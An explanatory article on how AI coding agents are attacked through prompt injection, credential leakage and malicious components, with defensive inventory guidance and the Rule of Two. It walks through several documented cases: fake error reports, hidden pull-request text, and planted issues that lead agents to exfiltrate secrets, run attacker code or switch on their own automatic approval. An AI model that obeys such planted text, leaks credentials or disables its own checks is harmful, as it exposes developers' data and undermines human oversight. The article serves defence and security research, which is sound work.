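# Prompt injection, leaked secrets and supply-chain attacks in AI developer tools

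## What AI developer tools do and the three threats they face

AI developer tools are programs that use a large language model to help people write, test and release software. The simplest suggest the next line of code, while the most capable read a whole project, run commands and call outside services until the task is done. They often have access to the developer's passwords and keys, and much of the text they read comes from strangers. This exposes them to three threats. The first is prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of the tool. The second is sensitive information disclosure, in which confidential data ends up where it should not, whether or not an attacker is involved. The third is supply-chain compromise, in which a component that the tool brings in is malicious.

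### From code completion to build pipelines

Code completion is the most limited kind of tool. A plug-in sends the text around the cursor to a model, shows the code that comes back, and inserts it only if the developer accepts it. Chat in an editor can draw on more files. The developer asks a question in a side panel, the program gathers files that look relevant, and the model answers or drafts an edit. With both tools, a person normally approves the model's output before it takes effect, although someone who accepts dozens of suggestions a day will not read them all with the same care.

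A coding agent removes most of that pause. It is a language model that completes a task by using tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Some agents run on the developer's laptop, and others run in the cloud on a temporary machine that holds a copy of the repository (the project's code and its history). Cloud agents return a proposed change for review.

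Agents also run in build pipelines, which software teams use to build, test and release code automatically. This practice is called continuous integration (CI), and the machine that carries out the jobs is a CI runner. An agent on a CI runner can start automatically when somebody files a bug report or proposes a change, often with nobody watching.

### One step of a coding agent

The model produces only text. Everything else falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. A single step then runs like this:

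1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. It includes the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and the record of earlier steps. It also includes any instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads automatically as guidance.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request that the harness do something, such as open a file or run the test suite.
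3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules, asks the developer for approval if the rules require it, and executes the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the next step begins.

A small task can take dozens of these steps. The check in the third step is ordinary code, so a rule enforced there can hold regardless of what the model has just read. Outside text enters in the fourth step. A fetched web page joins the developer's request in one long sequence, and Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, notes that no enforced trust boundary separates the two. When the model runs on its vendor's servers, the harness sends the context there, so a password in the context leaves the laptop even without an attack.

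### Sensitive configuration and who can reach it

A secret is a value that grants access, such as a password, an API key (which identifies one program to another), a token or a private key. Sensitive configuration is the wider category of settings that hold secrets or control what a tool may do.

| Where it sits | What it holds or decides |
|---|---|
| The .env file in a project folder | Database passwords and API keys that the program needs in order to run |
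| Cloud credential files in the home folder | Keys that may create, read or delete a company's servers and stored data |
| SSH keys and Git tokens | The power to log in to servers and to change code in shared repositories |
| Package registry settings, such as .npmrc | Tokens that may allow their holder to publish new versions of a package |
| Pipeline variables and workflow files | Deployment and signing keys, and the jobs that run with them |
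| Agent and editor settings | Which commands run without approval, and which add-ons start automatically |

The last row of the table may contain no secrets, but it is included because an attacker who can change those settings may gain lasting permission from one successful trick. The add-ons include MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to a model through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically when a set event occurs.

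An agent on a laptop usually gets access to all of this by default, because operating systems grant access mainly by user account. A program the developer starts runs under the developer's account. Unless something restricts it, the program can open any file the developer can and use the settings of the terminal that launched it. Git and the cloud providers' command-line programs also look up stored credentials by themselves, so an agent can use a key that never enters its context, even if the file holding the key is hidden from the model.

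Developers keep this arrangement because it is convenient. For example, an agent can't run the tests if it can't reach the test database. Cloud and pipeline agents start on a cleaner machine and receive only the credentials that somebody configured for the job, so they hold fewer of them, but these can include the key that signs a release.

### What the three threats are

The standard definitions come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The definition also covers accidents, since a legitimate user's input can have the same effect.

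In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* points out that the attacker never has to contact the model, because the model will eventually read the page. Indirect injection is the greater worry for coding tools because the person at the keyboard already has the access that an attacker wants. Direct injection becomes serious when a team lets strangers instruct an agent, for instance through a bot that answers anyone who addresses it in a public repository.

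The software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, after the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that users could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model drop its instructions by telling it to ignore them. Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of language-model risks, now calls prompt injection unavoidable, although the analogy with SQL injection suggested that a similar fix would be found. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that when the list first appeared, prompt injection seemed like something developers could largely avoid with enough care.

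Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Instructions hidden in a web page could redirect a user's chatbot while the user had that page open. The consequences they listed included data theft and attacks that spread from one system to the next, and they compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. That comparison was partly figurative for a chatbot in 2023, but it is close to literal for a coding agent with a terminal, because injected instructions can lead the agent to run commands.

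Sensitive information disclosure means that confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel. That channel may be the model's answer, but Respan lists others from OWASP's entry, including tool-call arguments, reasoning traces, logs and telemetry (the usage data that a program reports to its maker). Disclosure can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent copies a key into a log while fixing a bug. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover a model's hidden instructions and, SC Media reports, to keep credentials and tokens out of them.

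In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something that the victim obtains from a third party. Programmers have faced this risk for as long as they have reused one another's packages, and language models add third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves). The 2026 edition of OWASP's list also covers mislabeled model files. A coding agent's supply chain also includes editor extensions, MCP servers and skills (packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task). Malicious skills blur the boundary with prompt injection because they may consist entirely of text, whereas a malicious package can run code without influencing the model.

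### How the threats combine

A developer who maintains a public project might ask an agent to work through the open bug reports. One report, filed by an outsider, contains instructions meant for AI tools, and the harness adds it to the context with the others. If the model follows those instructions, it proposes opening the project's .env file, which contains a password. The harness allows this because agents routinely read project files, and the password enters the context. The model then proposes a second action that sends out the password in a web request or a public comment, and the attacker collects it. Moving data from the victim's environment to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

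A malicious package can steal the same file more directly. When the agent installs the package, its installation script runs under the developer's account, then reads and sends the file without involving the model. Both attacks exploit the assumption that any program running under the developer's account is acting on the developer's behalf. The attack that uses a bug report also exploits the assumption that such a report is only information.

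OWASP lists the first pattern as an example of injection. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (NTTデータ先端技術, 2026) quotes the passage, in which an attacker plants text in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket, and the text makes the user's model act with the user's higher privileges. The model can then copy out repositories, dump databases or change editor settings, which the attacker could not do directly.

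The damage an attack does depends on what the agent can do. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. One of its examples is an add-on that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes an OWASP diagram that draws the risks as rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and the final harm at the centre. Attacks move inward, but defenders are supposed to plan outward, starting from the harm they could least tolerate.

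### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP has published its Top 10 for LLM Applications since 2023, and security teams use it as a checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. In the 2026 edition, released in early August, prompt injection ranks first and sensitive information disclosure second, as they did in 2025. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and supply chain fell from third to fourth.

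The list only partly fits coding agents because it covers the model as a component inside an application. A separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications of December 2025, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. Many real incidents span both categories, and OWASP recommends reading both lists.

Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Wilson said that this time the project tested that expertise against thousands of real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using automated classifiers, it found that 6,639 of them (about 86%) were detailed enough to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP reasoned that a single noisy year of data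 should be able to change an entry's position but not rewrite the whole list.

The practitioners' vote broadly matched the incidents on two of the four risks, disclosure and excessive agency. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

Injection's first place reflects practitioners' votes far more than recorded incidents, but the weighting alone does not fully explain it. If OWASP had averaged ranks, an entry placed first by the vote and eleventh by the incidents would average 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus one quarter of 11), behind any entry placed second on both, which would average 2. Averaging scores instead could still leave injection on top, but only if the voters put it well ahead of everything else.

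OWASP attributes the gap to teams' strong efforts against injection, which mean that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project calls this the "defense effect", and concludes that the low count shows the defences are working.

That may be partly true, but the number of recorded injection incidents can't show it. That number depends on how many attacks people attempt, what share succeed, what share of the successful attacks victims notice and make public, and what share of those classifiers file under injection. Defence mainly lowers the share that succeed, but the total could be small because any of the four is small.

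Incident data may undercount prompt injection. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, so an injection that ends in deleted files could plausibly be counted there, and one that ends in a stolen key could be counted as disclosure. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in named products, so an attack on one company's private agent may never reach them. Spending on defence evidently does not remove a risk from the data, since companies spend heavily on preventing data leaks and disclosure still ranks high in the incident record.

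Some comments about the list also fit the explanation badly. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti endorses the defence effect but describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. OWASP could plausibly answer that the effective defences are permissions and approvals outside the model, which prevent incidents by stopping a fooled model from doing harm. Testing this would require comparing well-defended and poorly defended systems facing similar attacks, and a tally of incidents doesn't provide that comparison. The explanation is also too flexible, since a high incident count would have supported first place just as well.

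The better argument for ranking injection first is that models read untrusted text everywhere and, in OWASP's view as reported by Respan, have no clean equivalent of the parameterized query. OWASP therefore tells developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts this in principle but expects the industry to misread it as a call for more gates and approval steps. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves in new ways on every run, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance, and that teams should focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That is reasonable advice for a faulty code change, which a team can undo. It works less well for secrets, because a stolen key remains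 usable until it expires or someone revokes it.

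## How planted text takes control of a coding agent

### One stream of text

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text (unrelated to access tokens). A harness can label the parts that come from the vendor, the developer or a stranger, but the labels are only more tokens. The model predicts what comes next, and if it predicts a tool call, the harness acts on it. If a bug report contains a plausible instruction, the most likely continuation may be to carry it out, whoever wrote it.

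In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledges that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but argues that the comparison is dangerous. In the post's example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, so the candidate's data works as an instruction.

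Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and stored values differently by design, but a language model has no such built-in distinction. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data or scan for suspicious phrases, but each method imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Developers may therefore never stop prompt injection as thoroughly as they can stop SQL injection.

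Prompt injection is also harder to detect than SQL injection. A program can check for SQL injection by fixed rules because the attack relies on syntax. Prompt injection relies on meaning, as Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, and an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. A filter can estimate how likely a text is to be hostile, but it can't determine this with certainty.

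Coding agents have a further difficulty because their job includes following instructions in files. A developer who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project wants it to find the setup steps in the README and run them. A database can safely treat everything typed into a web form as data, because a customer's surname never needs to act as a command. An agent that refused to act on anything it read in a file could not do much of the work people want from it.

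David C suggests instead treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC post calls a language model "inherently confusable". The post advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For an unrestricted agent on a laptop, that is anything the developer's account can do.

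### Where planted text gets in

Any text that reaches the agent's context can carry instructions, but tools treat some text differently from the rest. The table runs roughly from text that tools treat almost as if the developer had written it to text they treat only as output. The rows overlap, since an error report or a web page usually arrives as a tool result. Skills and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply can also carry planted text, but they are add-ons that somebody chose to install.

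| Entry point | How it reaches the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The harness loads them automatically | Anyone who can place a file in the folder where the agent starts |
| Source code, comments and README files | The agent opens them while it works | Contributors, and the owner of any repository the developer downloads |
| Issues, pull requests and work items | The agent fetches them to sort or review them | In many public projects, anyone with an account |
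| Error reports | The agent fetches them from a monitoring service | Sometimes anyone who visits the website |
| Web pages | The agent searches the web or opens a built-in browser | Anyone |
| Other tool results | The harness adds the output of each command or service call | Whoever controls the program or service that answered |

Loading an instruction file automatically is safe only if the developer or a colleague wrote it. On 22 October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, where browsers save files. The file contained instructions to install a known malicious package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Forever said it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not establish how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). In Forever's own tests, similar files took control of Codex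 and Claude Code. This case is notable because the planted file was on a customer's machine, while the other cases described here come from researchers looking for weaknesses. However, the account relies on Forever's own report.

Ordinary repository text carries less authority, but an agent has to read it. Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, demonstrated the danger using Claude Code and a GitHub repository that looked clean. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists the dangers as prompt injection, exposed credentials and a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Skimming a project for malicious code before running it, as some developers do, offers little protection if the harmful part is an instruction that the agent turns into commands.

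Even a filename can carry instructions that take control of a coding agent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a flaw in the Windsurf editor, which added filenames to the model's prompt. Instructions in a filename could lead to data theft without any action by the user.

People without permission to change a project's code can still add text to the project through issues (bug reports and requests), work items (tasks on a team's board) and pull requests (proposed changes). On 21 July 2026 Manifold Security published a proof-of-concept attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work. The planted text was in a pull request's description, but the browser did not display it, so the agent read instructions that the human reviewer did not see. Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps passes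 such descriptions to agents and lets them run pipelines, open wiki pages and update work items. An attacker who can write only a pull request could therefore use the agent to reach sensitive data with the developer's permissions (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*).

Error reports look more reliable than they are because they seem to come from the team's own software. Sentry, a popular error-tracking service, gives each project a public identifier that websites include in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone who copies the identifier can send in a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, called "agentjacking". Tenet's researchers wrote a false report containing a suggested fix that looked like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked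 an agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the suggested command, which launched Tenet's code with the developer's privileges. Sentry's server only retrieved the text, and the agent ran the command through its own terminal. A team that assessed those two permissions separately could easily have missed the danger of combining them.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose identifiers would accept false reports, and it saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors. The 2,388 organisations are open to the first step of the attack but are not necessarily victims, since the attack also needs a developer who connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet's success rate was 85%, but accounts differ on which agents that figure covers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, applies it to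 the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, whereas Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. A single pooled rate can't rank the products, and it is less useful than Muncaster's report that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

An approval prompt before the command, or a limit on which servers the agent can contact, could still interrupt the attack. Tenet's claim that no security control catches it, because every step is authorised, therefore goes too far.

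Agents look up documentation on web pages, which anyone can publish. The Hacker News (2025) described an attack on Google's Antigravity editor in which a poisoned web source led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the editor. The model then sent them out by directing a browser to a malicious site. An agent can therefore leak data just by fetching a page, since the request itself can carry the data to whoever runs the site.

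A built-in browser increases the risk because it is part of a program that already works with the developer's files. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, November 2026) reported a class of embedded-browser flaws, called EMBRACE, in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could steal credentials and open local files, which an ordinary browser is supposed to prevent, and could also get agents to turn off their own safeguards.

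The remaining tool results come from commands that the agent chose to run. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one live part of a shared system, such as the backend service that the victim's program talks to. When the victim's agent runs a test, the service returns an error message that includes a plausible but harmful repair step, such as changing the permissions on a local file. The people who run the service are entitled to report its faults, but they have no authority over the developer's laptop. Fu and colleagues call this "direct" injection because a live source sends the text, although it is indirect by OWASP's definition.

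In the most revealing experiment, agents encountered the same text in three places. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the harmful action in 8.9% of runs when the text was in a static debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log and 93.3% when it was in an error message returned during the agent's own work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. Only the placement changed, and the text had the most influence as an error message, even though tools give error messages the lowest priority. The static file was not an instruction file, so the experiment doesn't show that an error message influences agents more than AGENTS.md does.

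In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues tried ten attacks in four programming languages on five models, 15 times per combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Those trials used a simple research harness, and the success rate fell to 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products resisted several messages that spelled out a sensitive command, but rewording those messages as general diagnostic advice brought the success rate much of the way back up. Nobody approved or refused actions during the trials, so the results apply to agents that work unattended. The five models in the main experiment are also older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026.

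### How a settings change turns text into running code

An injected instruction can make the agent do only what the harness permits. If the harness requires the developer to approve every command, the attacker is limited to actions the agent can take without approval, which often include editing project files.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, publicly listed as CVE-2025-53773, let an attacker who could get Copilot to edit a file also get it to run commands. In the attack Maloyan and Namiot describe, the attacker plants text in an issue or a code comment, and the developer asks Copilot to look at it. The text presents a change to the editor's settings as part of the fix. Copilot makes the edit, which switches on automatic approval. From then on, Copilot runs commands without asking the developer, so any later injection can run code on the machine.

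The flaw arose because Copilot could write to the folder that held its own configuration, and the approval setting did not count as security-sensitive. The permission check looked up the setting and applied it, as its programmers intended, but planted text can defeat a check if the model can rewrite the rule behind it. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring an explicit action from the user to turn on automatic approval. Liu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flaw under another number, CVE-2025-62222, so a team checking its patches should look up both numbers.

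Other editors had similar weaknesses. Over six months the security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in editors with AI features and named the collection IDEsaster, after IDE, short for "integrated development environment". The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, and 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers when The Hacker News reported them in December 2025. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor in the study. A likely reason is that the editors all act on their settings files, a design that dates from before agents, when changes to those files normally came from a person.

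Some settings attacks don't need to fool the model. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex ran the commands in its MCP server entries at startup without asking, according to The Hacker News. Anyone who could tamper with a repository's configuration files could therefore run code on the machine of a developer who opened the repository. Liu and colleagues note that exploits of this kind often take effect before the developer sees a startup warning.

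Removing the agent's terminal access doesn't fully prevent these attacks either. The same researchers found that an attack could still succeed by having the agent write harmful calls into source code, which the developer would later run during normal work.

### How often the attacks succeed

That finding comes from AIShellJack, a testing program that Liu and colleagues built. It contains 314 attack payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, the program loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the agent a normal coding task and logged the commands the agent executed. The researchers tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five codebases written in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript. The underlying models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, ranged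 from 41% to 84%.

The agents' problem-solving ability helped the attacker. When a payload contained a request for cloud credentials, the agent first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home folder because the first approach was inefficient. An attacker can therefore give a general instruction and leave the agent to work out the details of a machine the attacker has never seen.

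These rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. The tests used a rule file, a kind of instruction file, which carries more authority than any other entry point, and they ensured that the agent received it. The 84% therefore does not measure how often a stranger's comment deep in an issue would work. The tests also used Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, which date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the flaws that the researchers list affect only older versions of Cursor. The results first appeared in a 2025 paper, and the 2026 article repeats them, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Maloyan and Namiot give the 84% as the rate for data theft and the 41% as the rate for gaining a lasting foothold, but the 2026 article does not include this breakdown.

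Their own review draws on 78 studies and includes no replication experiments. It gives two different meanings to its most widely repeated figure, 85%. According to the abstract, adaptive attacks, which the attacker tunes against the particular defence, succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. According to the body and the conclusion, more than 85% of attacks compromise at least one major platform. The second claim comes from MCPSecBench, a benchmark with 17 types of attack on systems that use MCP.

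The benchmark figure of "more than 85%" means that at least 15 of the 17 types of attack worked on at least one platform. A type counts in full even if it fails on every other platform, so the figure is not the chance that a given attack succeeds against a given tool. For example, if three platforms each resisted half of the attack types, independently of one another, 87.5% of the types (1 − 0.5³) would beat at least one platform, although only 50% would beat any given platform. The figure also does not measure how well defences hold up against adaptive attacks.

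The abstract's version fits a different set of numbers better. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce results from Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks on six detection systems succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time. The average is about 86%, which may be what the abstract means. But only three of the six rates exceed 85%, and all six are for tools that screen text for injection, not complete coding agents with permission checks. Tenet's 85% for fake Sentry errors is unrelated to either figure.

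The review's abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction gives 31 and 12. The review also reports that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but it rates only five platforms, and 73% of five is not a whole number.

Maloyan and Namiot's ratings of individual products depend heavily on how people use the products. They rate Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low, partly because it asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. But Fu and colleagues recorded their 58.7% figure against Claude Code in what they describe as its default configuration, which let the harmful actions run without human approval. A low rating based on confirmation prompts applies only when the prompts appear and someone reads them.

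## Listing what the tool can read, run and send

The same coding agent can be fairly safe on one machine and badly exposed on another, depending largely on its settings and the credentials it can reach. Securing an agent therefore starts with listing the untrusted inputs it reads, the secrets it can reach, the actions it may take, and the outbound channels that could carry data to an outsider.

### Where to look

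Untrusted inputs are the easiest to list. A reviewer goes through the entry points described earlier, from instruction files to error reports, and notes which ones the agent reads and who can write to them. The list of connected MCP servers shows which outside services supply text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lists a user's servers in .claude.json in the home folder, but a project can add its own in .mcp.json, so the reviewer has to check both files.

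Secrets take longer to list because the agent inherits most of them from the developer's account. Finding them means checking the credential files listed earlier, the add-ons' configuration files and the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Listing only the variables' names is safer, because anything printed during an agent's session enters its context.

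Codex has a setting that controls which of these variables reach the commands it runs. By default, commands inherit all of them except those that an automatic filter removes, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter for names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A variable called DATABASE_URL would get through, although database URLs often include the password. The reviewer also has to check with the service that issued each token to see what the token covers and whether it allows changes.

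Some credentials exist only while a job is running. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked live GitHub pipelines and found that the standard step for downloading a repository writes an access token into the project's .git/config file. Two of the three simulators they compared missed all 14 attack routes that worked in the real pipelines, because they did not reproduce the runner's files and environment. An inventory based only on documentation can miss the same files and environment details.

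Claude Code's /permissions command shows every permission rule and the settings file it came from. It doesn't show everything the agent can do, because Claude Code also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without needing a rule, including some that print or search files. Anthropic also warns that a rule refusing a command matches only certain ways of writing it, so the command still belongs on a list of what the agent can do unless a sandbox enforces the refusal. That list also needs the permission mode, which determines whether a person, a classifier or nobody reviews the remaining actions.

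Outbound channels include anything that writes where an outsider can read or contacts an address that an attacker can influence. With Claude Code's web-fetching tool switched off, the agent can still reach the web if it can run download programs in the terminal. Even a channel that looks harmless, such as email to the agent's own user, can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send its user emails without approval. Those emails could include images hosted on outside sites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker.

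Monitoring can then test the written inventory. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that raises an alert when an agent reads credentials, changes files outside its workspace or contacts untrusted domains. An unexpected alert shows that the inventory is missing something. The inventory may still be incomplete if a run produces no alerts, since the agent may have had access that it didn't need for that task.

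### Two rules for reading the inventory

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal the data. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely.

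Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

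The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's rule also covers changes of state, such as when planted text makes an agent delete a production database. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this broader coverage but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

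Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule strict for coding agents. Meta's diagram lists source code under B, and editing code changes state, which is C. An agent working on real code therefore has both B and C even if its owner removes every password, so A is the only property it can give up.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a single add-on, GitHub's official MCP server, can supply all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. They filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for AI tools, as any GitHub user could have done. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched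 information from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) identifies the root cause as one token that covered every repository the user could reach. GitHub could not fix the flaw by patching the server alone, because the flaw was not in the server's code. Invariant Labs, which promotes its own monitoring products in the post, recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and to one repository per session. Either limit would have kept the private projects out of a session in which the agent was reading strangers' issues.

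GitHub (2025) announced in August that it would scan MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. This scanning can catch a leaked key but would probably not have caught a salary. The Azure DevOps attack that Underhill reported followed the same pattern, but used a pull request instead of an issue.

### Can a useful coding agent follow the rules?

In the Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, the commenter ares623 objected that much of the value of language models depends on having all three properties. If one is removed, ares623 argued, a person has to approve the tool's actions, and a busy person will approve everything, which in effect restores the missing property.

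Meta's main approach for coding agents is to remove A, the exposure to untrusted input. Its hypothetical "internal coder" can change production systems with little human intervention, but a filter limits what it reads based on who wrote it. This filter suits a company's internal code better than a public project whose bug reports come from strangers. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Planted text stays in the context after the switch, so the agent must also lose the ability to change anything important. Meta concedes that some uses will be hard to fit, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

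Willison prefers to stop the tool from sending data out, which usually limits the tool's usefulness the least. If a coding agent must see credentials, he recommends using ones for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft does less damage.

Developers can also split a job between agents or models. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A separate model with no project files and no network access reads each report and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", so planted text can change only that answer. But if the job is split carelessly, the agents can break the Rule of Two together even when each follows it alone. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives the example of one agent that reads untrusted email, another that reads private records and a third that receives text from both and can make payments.

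Good evidence supports the worry about careless approval. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, would have blocked 89%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injection attacks against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant human approval, but wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a routine setup step. The classifier seems to catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, but it would still have missed 11% of those in the test, so it is worth limiting what a missed command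 could reach.

### A worked example

The following project is invented. A developer maintains a small web service that takes bookings for a climbing gym. The code is public, and the developer uses a coding agent on a laptop. The inventory finds:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs (5) | Public issues; outsiders' pull requests; error reports; web pages; documentation inside third-party packages |
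| Credentials (6) | Test database password; live payment key; cloud key; GitHub token; npm publishing token; SSH key for the production server |
| Outbound channels (4) | Terminal commands with network access; the web-fetching tool; public comments and pull requests; an MCP server that publishes diagrams at public links |

The agent can run commands and edit files without approval, so any input could lead it to read any credential and send it through any channel. That gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 paths. The developer considers three changes, each counted here from the original setup:

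| Change | Calculation | Paths left | Paths removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read only team members' issues and pull requests | 3 × 6 × 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Remove every credential except the test database password and the GitHub token | 5 × 2 × 4 | 40 | 80 |
| Block network access from the terminal and uninstall the diagram server | 5 × 6 × 2 | 60 | 60 |

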